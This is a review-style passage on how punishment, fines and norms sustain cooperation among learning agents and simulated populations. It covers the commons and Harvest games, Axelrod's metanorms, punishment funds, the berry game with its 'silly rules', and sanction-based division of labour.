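An experiment to show that agents punish over-harvesting would need to find that agents who had just stripped a patch were tagged more often than others at the same distance from the tagger and with as many apples around them. It would also need to show that tagged agents harvested more carefully afterwards, including when no tagger was nearby. A useful control would remove agents at random, as often and for as long as tagging does. If the apples recovered just as well, having fewer harvesters would be enough to explain the recovery.

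A beam can also take points from its target without removing it from the game. The reviewer doubted Perolat and colleagues' claim that a time-out is more realistic than a fine because it acts within the game and not just on the score, and had asked for a comparison with explicit penalties. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used such a beam in a similar game called Harvest, where each use took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Groups of five self-interested learners failed to preserve the apples. They did much better when one of the five also lost reward for earning less than the others, which gave it an incentive to fine them.

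A drop in the number of harvesters can't explain this improvement. The fines also worked only if the envious agent's discomfort coincided with the over-harvesting that caused it. This is much better evidence of punishment, although Hughes and colleagues give reasons why over-harvesters might receive most of the fines and then assume that they do. But it isn't quite the comparison the reviewer wanted, because the learning algorithm, the number of agents and the regrowth rates also differ from those in the commons game.

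### Tagging when there is nothing to punish

Agents also learn to tag in a game where over-harvesting is impossible. In Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues introduced earlier in 2017, two agents collect apples that reappear a fixed time after someone picks them, however few are left. Two hits with the beam remove a rival for a set period. Agents get no reward for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to themselves.

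Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples reappeared and how long a removed agent stayed away. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer, which gave the attacker more time alone after each successful attack. When apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them, an agent gained nothing by removing the other, and the agents stayed peaceful.

The agents' design also affected how often they fired. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more, since the extra apples arrive only after the rival has gone. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. Agents trained on a larger store of past experience fired less, because practice improved dodging more than aiming.

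Leibo and colleagues count frequent use of the beam as defection. By that definition, most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent does better by attacking whether or not its rival attacks. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Agents in the commons game have the same motive for firing, and removing a rival also helps the stock by leaving fewer agents to harvest it.

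### Later environments

Benchmarks built on the commons game have mostly kept exclusion as the expected solution. *Melting Pot 2.0* has an open version and one with rooms that one agent can defend. Self-interested agents trained on the open version don't harvest sustainably, even though they can zap one another. This seems to conflict with the recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw on their open map. Slower regrowth may partly explain the difference. A spot with one apple nearby has a 0.1% chance of refilling at each step, a tenth of the original game's rate, and even in a dense patch the chance is only 2.5%.

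*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) reports that in the version with rooms, agents learn to zap invaders in the corridor and then look after their own apples. In a harder version, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to guard it together and trust each other not to strip it of apples. The designers found this very difficult to train. To create reliable partners for the tests, they penalised some agents during training for crossing the middle of the room, until those agents stopped crossing it.

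Agapiou and colleagues advise keeping visitors out of these shared rooms even if the visitors would harvest sustainably. This is plain exclusion, since the visitors have done nothing that needs correcting. In principle agents could take turns and share the apples more equally, but Agapiou and colleagues have never seen them learn to do so. The open version comes closer to punishment, because two visitors there harvest unsustainably and the intended solution is to zap them whenever they get too close to a patch. But the zap comes before the visitor takes anything, so it serves more to prevent harvesting than to penalize it.

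Some newer agents preserve the apples with little or no fighting. In the version of Harvest used in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a zap sends its target to a random starting place instead of removing it. For all but two of the algorithms tested, zapping fell towards zero during training, while the apples came to last the full 500 steps of each episode. This kind of commons can therefore survive without conflict, but self-interested agents may not stop zapping one another, since these methods build fairness into what the agents learn.

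Gallego found another peaceful solution in Gathering by having language models write the agents' programs. Models given only the average reward wrote elaborate combat routines. Models also given the four social measures wrote programs that divided the map so that each agent collected the apples nearest to it, and no agent fired. The two approaches collected almost the same number of apples (4.58 and 4.59 per step with the stronger model). However, all ten agents ran the same program, so no agent had to defend its area against one that ignored the boundaries.

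Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a hit. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), stunning a neighbour is part of defecting. Two agents that don't stun each other and sometimes wait for apples to regrow earn about 0.3 per step each, while two that stun each other and strip the apples earn about 0.06. An agent that defects while the other cooperates earns about 0.9. Because defectors both stun and strip the apples, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the damage comes from stunning.

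*Gossip Agents* (2026) instead interprets a hit according to the target's past behaviour. An agent loses standing with an observer if it takes one of the last two apples in the observer's view or fires at an agent in good standing. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation doesn't change the shooter's reputation. This distinguishes sanctions from unprovoked attacks, which the original four measures couldn't do. The shooter also gets no direct reward for a sanction and loses time it could have spent collecting apples.

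## Who bears the cost of punishing

A tagger in the commons game gains from its own hits, but a punisher in the pot game gives up some of its payoff for a benefit that it shares with contributors who don't punish. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, describe a widespread belief that these contributors, called second-order free-riders, are among the biggest obstacles to stable punishment.

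### Why a learner stops punishing

't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré (2008), in *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning*, study a game in which each round has two stages. All agents first choose whether to cooperate. Each can then pay a fee to fine the agent it watches, if that agent defected. A learner in this game adjusts its probability of cooperating and also its probability of punishing a defection, η. If the watched agent cooperates with probability μ, punishing costs the learner on average

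fee × η × (1 − μ)

per round. Raising η increases this cost and brings in nothing that round. A learner that follows its immediate expected reward uphill therefore punishes less and less, as long as the watched agent sometimes defects. The possible benefit, a later rise in μ, never enters the calculation because the learner treats μ as fixed. When 't Hoen and colleagues trained four learners of this kind, punishment died out and everyone ended up defecting.

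As long as the watched agent doesn't defect, a high η does not reduce the punisher's reward. But nothing keeps η high, and it can drift down unnoticed until somebody defects again. Several of the theories below have the same weakness.

Larger groups weaken the incentive to punish because more agents share the benefit. In the four-player pot game, reforming a free-rider costs the punisher 5 tokens and earns them 8 per round. If sixteen people play and the experimenter still multiplies the pot by 1.6, each token returns only 0.1 to each player, so free-riding gains 18 tokens and takes seven punishment points to deter. The punisher then pays 7 tokens and gets back 2 per round, so they need four rounds to recover the cost.

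Some models make punishment part of cooperating, so no agent can cooperate and leave the punishing to others. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents learn whether to cooperate, but not whether to punish. Each round, every cooperator has a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours, with a fee for each one. These fees make cooperating even less profitable. Without them, a cooperator earns 0.4 less per round across its four games than it would by defecting. If all four neighbours defect and the fee is 0.4, its expected fees are a further 0.2 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.32 per round.

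About 47% of the agents cooperated when there was no punishment. Punishment raised that share when the punisher's fee was low, but almost no agents cooperated when the fee was high and the fine was small, since defecting was the only way to avoid the fee. The shift between these outcomes can be abrupt. With a fee of 0.4, cooperation died out in a sample run with a fine of 0.62 and took over in one with a fine of 0.63.

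The fee for punishing also affects how much people contribute. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), contributions in groups of ten stayed high over successive generations of participants when punishing cost 1 cent. They dipped and recovered when it cost 2 cents, and fell to a fairly low level when it cost 5 cents.

### Fining those who don't fine

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that groups maintain a norm by punishing both members who break it and members who fail to punish violations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the two simulations behind this idea. Twenty agents take turns at a chance to defect, which gains the defector 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. For each chance, the simulation randomly draws S, the probability that any given agent will see a defection. An agent defects if its boldness exceeds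 S. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After every four rounds, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves and the lowest scorers leave none, with occasional mutations.

In the simulation without Axelrod's remedy, vengeful agents are at a disadvantage. An agent that punishes five defectors loses 10 by doing so, more than the 9 each defector loses from that punishment. Agents become less vengeful and then bolder, and the norm against defecting collapses.

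Under Axelrod's remedy, the metanorm, an agent that sees a defection and ignores it can be fined 9. Any of the other 18 agents may notice and impose the fine, again losing 2 itself. This creates a regress, since someone must also punish the agents who don't enforce the metanorm. Axelrod avoided the regress by assuming that a single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment, so no agent can punish defectors and leave the metanorm to others. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, but other researchers who rebuilt the model found that norms could emerge without it.

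Axelrod ran the metanorm simulation five times for 100 generations each, and the norm took hold every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each, and the norm usually collapsed in the end.

To see why, suppose that all agents are fully vengeful. A defector gains 4 points on every other agent, 3 from its own gain and 1 from their loss. It expects to lose 9 × 19 × S = 171S points to punishment, while each of the others expects to lose 2S by punishing it. Defecting therefore puts it ahead only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. The only defections left are those that few agents are likely to see. But an agent that sees one can ignore it almost as safely. It saves 2 points and expects to lose 9 × 18 × S, which is less than 2 if S is below 1.2%. Forgiving agents then become more common, and the more of them there are, the safer it is to forgive. When nobody defects,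 vengefulness makes no difference to scores, so it can drift to a low level by chance.

A stronger temptation to defect protected the norm. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the threshold for S rose to 11/169, or 6.5%. Agents then defected more visibly, those who ignored a defection were more likely to be caught, and the norm held in almost all runs. Making the metanorm's fees and fines ten times smaller caused the norm to collapse quickly. Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller fines more realistic, because people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at colleagues for failing to complain about it.

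*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) studies a stricter rule, under which agents punish defectors, those who don't punish defectors, and those who don't punish the non-punishers. Such a rule can hold a group to cooperation or to any other behaviour. For example, a group of twenty might require everyone to burn 5 tokens each round, with every member fining anyone 3 tokens for failing to burn them or failing to impose a fine. Obeying costs 5 tokens and disobeying costs 19 × 3 = 57, even if burning tokens does no good. Such fines also protect a harmful rule against a better one, since the first agents to switch would have to pay them. Punishment can therefore explain why a behaviour persists, whether or not the behaviour is useful.

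The rule also doesn't explain how punishment starts. A single punisher among nineteen defectors pays nineteen fees a round, and no one else has a reason to join in. According to Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary of the 1992 result, even when punishing benefits the punisher overall, punishers may spread at first but remain a modest share of the population, because cooperators who don't punish can exploit them. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*. In simulations they consider more realistic, punishment and cooperation evolve easily through their benefits to individuals, even in fairly large groups.

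### The freedom to stay out

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) argue in *Via Freedom to Coercion* that costly punishment can become established only if people can opt out of the common project.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) gives a numerical example in which groups of up to five can take part in a project. Each contribution of 1 triples, and the other participants share the result. Each participant earns 2 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does. Anyone who stays out earns 1. Agents mostly copy others who earn more and occasionally switch strategy at random.

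Free-riders earn more than contributors and replace them. Staying out then earns more than joining a group of free-riders, so most agents stop participating. Once few participants are left, two contributors who happen to meet earn 2 each, more than those who stay out, and contributing spreads again. Each time this happens, punishers can also spread, because there are few free-riders to fine. Once punishers are common, their fines keep free-riders from returning.

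Sigmund and colleagues also consider a punishment fund, which participants pay into before the project starts. This is a first step from peer punishment towards an institution, a little like paying for a police force. They compare versions where punishers fine only free-riders with versions where punishers also fine second-order free-riders. For a population of 100, their formulas give the following long-run shares when random switches are rare and agents always copy whoever earns more.

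| Available punishment | Fines for free-riders only | Fines for second-order free-riders too |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | 94% peer punishers | 94% peer punishers |
| Fund | 14% pay into the fund | 100% pay into the fund |
| Both | 95% peer punishers | 100% pay into the fund |

Fining contributors who don't punish barely helps peer punishers, because when everyone contributes, a punisher looks the same as a contributor who would never punish. Payments into a fund are visible even when there is nobody to punish. In the example, a contributor who skips the payment of 0.7 loses 0.7 for each of the four others who paid, or 2.8 in total. The fund also ends the regress, because it imposes the fines itself and its members have no separate duty to punish that they could shirk. But members pay into the fund even when everyone contributes, so they earn 1.3 each, while peer punishers with nobody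 to fine earn 2.

Both systems depend on the option to stay out. If the project is compulsory, only free-riders remain in the long run, with or without a fund. EvoLudo's *Via Freedom to Coercion*, a tutorial on the 2007 model, gives the climate as an example of a project that nobody can leave. Even the option to stay out may not be enough. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) found that cooperation failed in simulations when groups admitted anyone who wanted to join, and lasted when every existing member had to approve a newcomer. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) notes that in very large populations, second-order free-riders usually prevent punishment funds from emerging, even when participation is optional. In its own model,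 a matching fund that rewards cooperators gets the punishment fund started.

Sigmund and colleagues also leave out antisocial punishment, and they don't specify how agents set up the fund or who controls it.

Groups can also share the burden without a fund. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish cheaters together, as the Turkana do. In the laboratory, people sometimes settle on a single punisher instead. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) gave some participants a greater ability to punish than others. Without discussion, groups tended to leave punishment to the strongest member, even when that person lost money by punishing.

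### Learners that predict the effect of a fine

In most of these models, agents learn by imitation, comparing their earnings with those of others. An independent learner compares only its own earnings from different actions. 't Hoen and colleagues gave such a learner a rough forecast of how punishing would affect the agent it watches.

The learner keeps a running estimate of how often the watched agent cooperates. For each action it might take, it predicts

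next estimate = current estimate + (average change per round over the last ten rounds) × (share of those rounds in which it took that action).

Suppose the estimate rose from 0.5 to 0.6 over ten rounds, and the learner punished in eight of them. The average change is 0.01 per round, so the learner predicts a rise of 0.008 if it punishes and 0.002 if it doesn't. It then uses these predictions and the fee to work out whether punishing more, less or as much as before would bring the highest reward.

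This is a crude way to infer cause and effect, because if the watched agent is becoming more cooperative for some other reason, the learner credits whatever it has been doing most. Still, it seems to have worked well enough here. In the basic version, the agents stand in a ring and each can punish only its neighbour. Groups of up to 20 learned to cooperate almost fully. Groups of 256 reached a high but somewhat lower level. They reached full cooperation when each agent could watch and punish ten others, but only after a deeper initial slump and longer learning. In a test with four agents, the agents settled on always cooperating and punishing about half of defections, although a 20% chance of a fine would have been enough to deter defection.

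The ring removes much of the incentive to leave punishment to others, because each agent is the only one that can punish its neighbour, although the benefit still goes to the whole group. The fee for punishing was also low, at 0.1. Full cooperation earned each of the 256 agents 30 per round, so if rewards rise evenly with the number of cooperators, one more cooperator is worth about 0.12 per round to each of them. An agent whose fine permanently reforms its neighbour would then recover the fee after one round. 't Hoen and colleagues report that agents effectively ignored punishment if the fee was too high and the fine too low.

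The experiments also covered only groups in which every agent used the same algorithm. A learner using it has little to gain from fining an agent that doesn't adapt, and the algorithm is designed to stop punishing in that case. In another version, an agent could respond to a defection only by fining the entire group, including itself. Those agents also learned to cooperate eventually, but cooperation in the larger groups first fell almost to zero.

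### Envy and guilt as built-in motives

An agent doesn't need to predict the effects of a fine if it has another reason to impose one. Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of N agents, agent i with reward rᵢ acts as if its reward were

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

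The α term is a simple model of envy that grows as others get further ahead of the agent, and the β term models guilt, growing as the agent gets further ahead of others. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Agents in their games collect apples at different times, so the formula compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. Every agent can see everyone's total.

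Envy can make a fine worth its fee, but not at any price. In the four-player pot game, a deduction point costs the punisher 1 token and the free-rider 3, so the gap between them shrinks by 2. But the punisher also falls 1 token behind each of the two contributors who didn't punish. Its total shortfall is unchanged and it has lost a token, so no amount of envy makes the point worth assigning. In general, a lone envious contributor gains by fining a free-rider who stays ahead of it only if

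fine ÷ fee > (N − 1) × (1 + α)/α.

With α = 5, the fine must be more than 3.6 times the fee in a group of four and more than 4.8 times in a group of five. In Harvest, with its groups of five, the fine was 50 times the fee, which may partly explain why a single envious agent was enough to preserve the apples. The comparison is rough, since a 50-point fine probably wipes out more than the target's lead, and the formula doesn't count the excess.

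The group in Harvest collected many more apples but lost much of the gain to fines, as people did in the shorter laboratory experiments.

Envy didn't help in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. Fines discourage agents from taking too many apples, which is all that Harvest requires. In Cleanup, an agent has to learn to clean the river, and a fine for picking apples doesn't direct it there. Guilt worked better. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river, which produced more apples for everyone and so reduced the discomfort of being ahead. No agent had to give up reward to punish others, but most of the group had to be capable of guilt, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

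Hughes and colleagues found that guilt, like envy, stopped helping when they delayed the signal. They suggest that both give the agent an immediate reason to avoid behaviour whose harm comes much later.

An envious agent still loses points when it punishes. It punishes because the designer has added a term to its objective that makes the loss worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether such a term could arise without a designer, noting that nobody had yet shown that aversion to inequality emerges when learning agents evolve.

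### Letting the punisher keep the fine

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), only the target loses anything when it is punished. Agents play a game in pairs, and each chooses an action for itself and an action to penalise in its partner. If the partner takes the penalised action, the fine passes from the partner to the punisher. There is no fee for penalising, even if the partner takes a different action. Fines leave the group's total unchanged, whereas fees and fines in the pot game destroy tokens.

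Schmid and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and a lone defector earns 1.5 while its partner loses 0.5. They found that a fine of 2 worked best, and they report that pairs of Q-learners then cooperated fully.

The rule rewards an agent equally for penalising a cooperator and for penalising a defector. If both agents cooperate and penalise defection, each earns 1 and collects no fines. Either could earn 3 by penalising cooperation instead. The table shows the best reply to each move in a single round.

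| Partner's move | Best reply | Earnings from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, penalise defection | Cooperate, penalise cooperation | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Cooperate, penalise cooperation | Defect, penalise cooperation | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 |
| Defect, penalise cooperation | Defect, penalise defection | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Defect, penalise defection | Cooperate, penalise defection | −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 |

The best replies form a cycle, and penalising nothing is never a best reply. So for any pair of definite moves, at least one agent can gain by changing its move alone, which means that no such pair is an equilibrium. This includes mutual cooperation, whatever the two agents penalise.

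An equilibrium exists if agents choose at random. An agent's partner does best by always penalising whichever action the agent chooses more than half the time, which makes the other action better for the agent. So in equilibrium each agent cooperates exactly half the time. Each penalises cooperation with probability 3/8 and defection with probability 5/8, and the difference in expected penalties cancels out the 0.5 gained by defecting. The average payoff is 0.5, half of what full cooperation would bring.

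Repeating the game doesn't avoid this result in the usual way, through the threat of later retaliation, because the two Q-learners don't condition their moves on earlier rounds.

Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that their game has no stable equilibrium, and suggest that the agents may settle on cooperation because they explore less and less over the 4,000 rounds. If so, the agents cooperate because they have stopped trying the moves that would bring higher rewards, and learners that kept exploring might start to cycle. The timing is also puzzling, because the agents seem to reach full cooperation after about 500 rounds, when the stated exploration schedule would still have them choosing at random seven times out of eight.

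Schmid and colleagues then tried a public goods game with 32, 64 and 128 Q-learners, which met in random pairs to penalise each other. When the fines were large enough, more than 90% of agents cooperated. With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 cooperated and penalised defection, 10 cooperated and penalised cooperation, and 4 defected and penalised cooperation. In that population, an agent loses about 125 per round in fines if it defects and about 35 if it cooperates, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate. By comparison, a cooperator earns at most 1 from the public goods game itself.

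They also give agents a strong reason to penalise cooperation. Since 60 of the 64 agents cooperate, penalising cooperation would bring in about 150 per round, compared with about 10 for penalising defection. The 50 agents that keep cooperation going pass up most of that money. If they learned to collect it, cooperating would cost more than defecting.

In the ring of 't Hoen and colleagues, agents learn whether to punish but can fine only defectors, whereas Schmid's agents must also learn whom to punish. Giving the fine to the agent that punishes solves the problem of the fee, but it also rewards agents for penalising whatever behaviour is most common. A designer could reward them only for punishing agents that the environment has marked as offenders, but then the designer would decide what counts as an offence instead of the agents.

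## Learning to enforce a rule that is already given

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) build the rules into the environment. Any agent that breaks a rule is marked, and other agents earn a reward for punishing it. The agents still have to learn how to punish and how to comply. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a law speaker announced which acts were unlawful but no public body enforced the law, so citizens dealt with outlaws themselves.

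### A poison that acts late

Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, forage on a small grid for berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and berries grow back fast enough that the agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each berry it eats is worth only 1 point.

By that time the agent has eaten many other berries, and only its colour distinguishes the harmful one. Working out which earlier action caused a later gain or loss is called the credit assignment problem. The training method probably makes this harder. Each agent updates its network from stretches of 100 steps, so eating a pink berry and the drop in reward it causes can't fall within the same stretch.

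Agents can also fire a punishing beam at one another. Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three conditions. In the first, there is no rule and no agent is marked. In the second, eating a pink berry marks the eater. In the third, eating either a pink berry or a harmless teal one marks the eater. The mark is a change of colour that other agents can see but the offender can't, and it disappears after the beam hits the offender.

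| Target of the beam | Shooter | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The shooter always loses 20 points, but if the target has a mark, the shooter also receives the 35-point fine, for a net gain of 15. An agent that ignores the marks therefore gains on average only if more than 20/35 of its targets, or 57%, have one. The net gain of 15 is less than the value of four berries, so during a long chase an agent can miss out on more points from berries than it gains from the hit.

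An agent gains 4 points from eating a forbidden berry but loses 35 if punished. Even if the berry is harmless, eating it loses points on average once others punish more than 4/35 of violations, or about 11%. The group loses 20 points with each correct punishment. If a punishment prevents one later poisoning, the group recovers the loss after seven berries, because each then brings 4 points instead of 1.

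### Enforcement comes before compliance

Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid pink berries. They spent as much time poisoned late in training as at the beginning.

Agents given a rule learn to enforce it and then to follow it, in a fairly clear order. At first they fire at random, but they soon stop hitting unmarked agents because they lose points for it. They stop fastest when there is no rule, since punishing is never rewarded then. Hits on marked agents then become more frequent as the agents get better at spotting offenders, chasing them and aiming. Finally, the agents eat fewer forbidden berries, and punishments fall because there are fewer offenders. After this initial learning, the group earns more than it would without the rule, even after subtracting the points lost through punishing.

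Agents learn to comply only after others have learned to enforce the rule, because an agent can't see its own mark. An agent that is hit within a few steps of eating a pink berry can connect the two. If others are slow or clumsy at punishing, many violations go unpunished, and the hits that do come may be almost as hard to trace to the berry as the poison is.

People seem to learn in the opposite order, complying before they enforce. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, early enforcement builds on early compliance. People tend to like behaviour they are used to seeing, and they are less friendly towards anyone who behaves in an unfamiliar way. The order may differ because children grow up among adults who already enforce the rules, whereas all the agents in the berry game begin equally ignorant.

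### What a pointless rule adds

The ban on teal berries, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule", protects nobody, and the group loses 20 points each time an agent is punished for breaking it. The ban helped the agents learn to avoid the poison, even though one would expect it to make the group poorer.

Early in training, agents with both rules ate more forbidden berries than agents with one rule, because there were twice as many to eat. They also punished one another more. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the agents with one rule, and they spent less time poisoned.

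The gain in points was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided the billion steps of training into ten equal periods and compared 15 populations in each condition. The groups with the pointless rule earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth is not statistically significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. By the end of training, they had no clear advantage. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), suggests two possible reasons. Upholding a pointless rule may reduce what agents earn, and some agents may avoid poison by moving more slowly, which also means they eat less.

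The proposed explanation is that agents get more practice at punishing. Chasing an offender, aiming and firing are the same whichever rule the offender broke, so an agent that has learned to punish teal-eaters can also punish pink-eaters. Compliance doesn't carry over in this way, because learning to avoid teal berries doesn't teach an agent to avoid pink ones. But compliance benefits indirectly, because the extra violations train better enforcers, who make every rule easier to learn.

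The design makes this transfer about as easy as it could be. A marked agent looks the same whichever berry it ate, so an enforcer doesn't need to know which rule the agent broke, or even that there are two rules. Less of the skill may carry over when the violations look very different, as they do for someone enforcing both a dress code and a speed limit.

Differences between populations fit the practice explanation. With one rule, populations that punished more in the first 200 million steps spent much less time poisoned in the next 200 million (r = −0.79). With two rules, the correlation was weaker and could be due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15), but there was less variation to explain because all of these populations punished a lot early on and spent little time poisoned later.

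An agent's behaviour in a shared world depends on what the other agents are doing. Köster and colleagues therefore copied agents at 20 points in training and tested each copy alone in an empty room with one object, either a berry or a marked agent. The copies didn't learn during the test, which lasted at most 30 steps. Agents trained with two rules were slower to approach the pink berry and quicker to punish the marked agent. Across populations trained with one rule, readiness to punish early in training again predicted later avoidance of the pink berry (r = −0.86). With two rules, the correlation was −0.46 (p = 0.085).

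These tests show that the agents themselves had changed, not only the other agents around them. The tests don't rule out that some populations learn everything faster, which would produce the same correlations. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence because the conditions differed only in the extra rule. A more direct way to test the effect of practice would be to mark some agents at random, which would give enforcers more targets without adding a rule.

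The 2020 version also reports that some populations with one rule relapsed into firing at unmarked agents, while none of those with two rules did. The pointless rule tended to help more when the team increased the number of players, the number of berry colours or the delay of the poison, but none of these trends was steady. The benefit peaked at eight players, the number in the main experiment, so it's hard to know how far the result would extend to other settings.

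### What the designer supplies

The berry game leaves parts of peer punishment unexplained. The designer chooses which berries are forbidden, so the agents never have to agree on a rule. Agents are also rewarded for punishing offenders, so second-order free-riding doesn't arise. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how such a reward could come about. They expect that if the environment also marked agents who ignored a violation, others would learn to punish those agents too, much as in Axelrod's metanorm.

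The third feature is that food is abundant, so the game isn't a social dilemma. An agent benefits from avoiding pink berries, and would avoid them without punishment if it knew what they did. A free-rider in the pot game, by contrast, knows what it gains by keeping its tokens. The berry experiment shows that punishment can teach agents something that is in their own interest. Making them give up a real advantage may be harder, although the agents did so on a small scale when they learned to forgo 4 points by avoiding the harmless teal berries.

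### Pointless rules as a source of information

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) had already argued that pointless rules can help a group, but for a different reason. They call a rule silly if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who smoke even the feathers of their arrows and keep finished arrows warm. In one season the men carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of the arrows. One man is mocked for making his arrows too long and using brightly coloured feathers.

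The model has a hundred group members who meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one member is a potential victim and the other is a bystander, and an outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when it doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change. Members can leave at any time and earn 0 from then on. Even if members lose no points in other ways, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the group are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, but each meeting reveals whether one more bystander punishes. Meetings over silly rules provide this information without the risk that the victim loses a point.

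Suppose some shock leaves members believing that 60% of the group are punishers, but only as firmly as if they had seen two people (1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, in the model's terms). If the next bystander doesn't punish, members' estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 40%, and they may leave a group that was worth staying in. If nine meetings in ten concern silly rules, members see about ten bystanders for each important meeting, so one unlucky encounter matters less.

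In simulations where signaling reduced agents' payoffs by a small enough amount, about three-quarters of groups with this many silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage too, because membership was no longer worthwhile.

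Punishers provide this information by signaling at every meeting that they will punish, and each signal slightly lowers their score. If 60% of members are punishers, a potential victim gains 0.2 points on average from an important meeting, or 0.1 per member. If every rule is important, a signal that takes 0.02 points uses up a fifth of the gain per member. With nine silly meetings for each important one, a punisher loses 0.2 points to signals for every 0.1 gained, and would do better to leave. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when each signal took 0.02 points and members were already confident about the share of punishers.

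Punishing is a fixed trait in this model, so agents don't have to learn it. Silly rules help members judge whether others will enforce the important ones, whereas in the berry game they help agents become better enforcers. Both effects could operate in the same group, but neither explains where silly rules come from. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) attributes them to the fact that conventions are arbitrary, including conventions about what to sanction. Once such a rule exists, fines can keep it in place, as Boyd and Richerson showed.

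### Sanctions that fill unpaid jobs

*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the problem in a different way. Its agents apply the group's sanctions automatically and learn only which job to do. A separate search procedure finds the rules.

In one of their games, each agent on a grid can forage, hunt, clean or serve as a soldier. Hunting earns more reward than foraging but needs at least five hunters close together. Cleaning and soldiering earn no reward, but waste builds up and lowers everyone's rewards if nobody cleans, and raiders steal rewards if nobody serves as a soldier. Self-interested learners all end up foraging, which is the easiest rewarded job to learn.

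A norm in this model is a table of payments between jobs. For example, hunters might give a certain amount to each neighbouring cleaner, or take a certain amount from each neighbouring forager. As with the fines in Schmid and colleagues' games, whatever one agent loses another gains. The search begins with a random table and changes it slightly, and the agents then learn their jobs again under it. The search keeps the change if the group's average payoff, minus a deduction for each rule in the table, rises.

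When waste was a problem but raids weren't, one search produced a norm under which hunters take 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters therefore earns 4.8 per step. If it is the only cleaner nearby and switches to hunting, waste builds up until hunting earns nothing. When raids were also a problem, a similar norm added a payment of 0.42 to soldiers. Fines alone had failed to get the envious agents of Hughes and colleagues to clean their river, but here the payments lead learners directly to the needed job.

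Groups with these norms earned more than groups of altruists, who tried to maximise their neighbours' earnings. The groups with norms also came closest to a benchmark in which the search assigned every agent its job directly.

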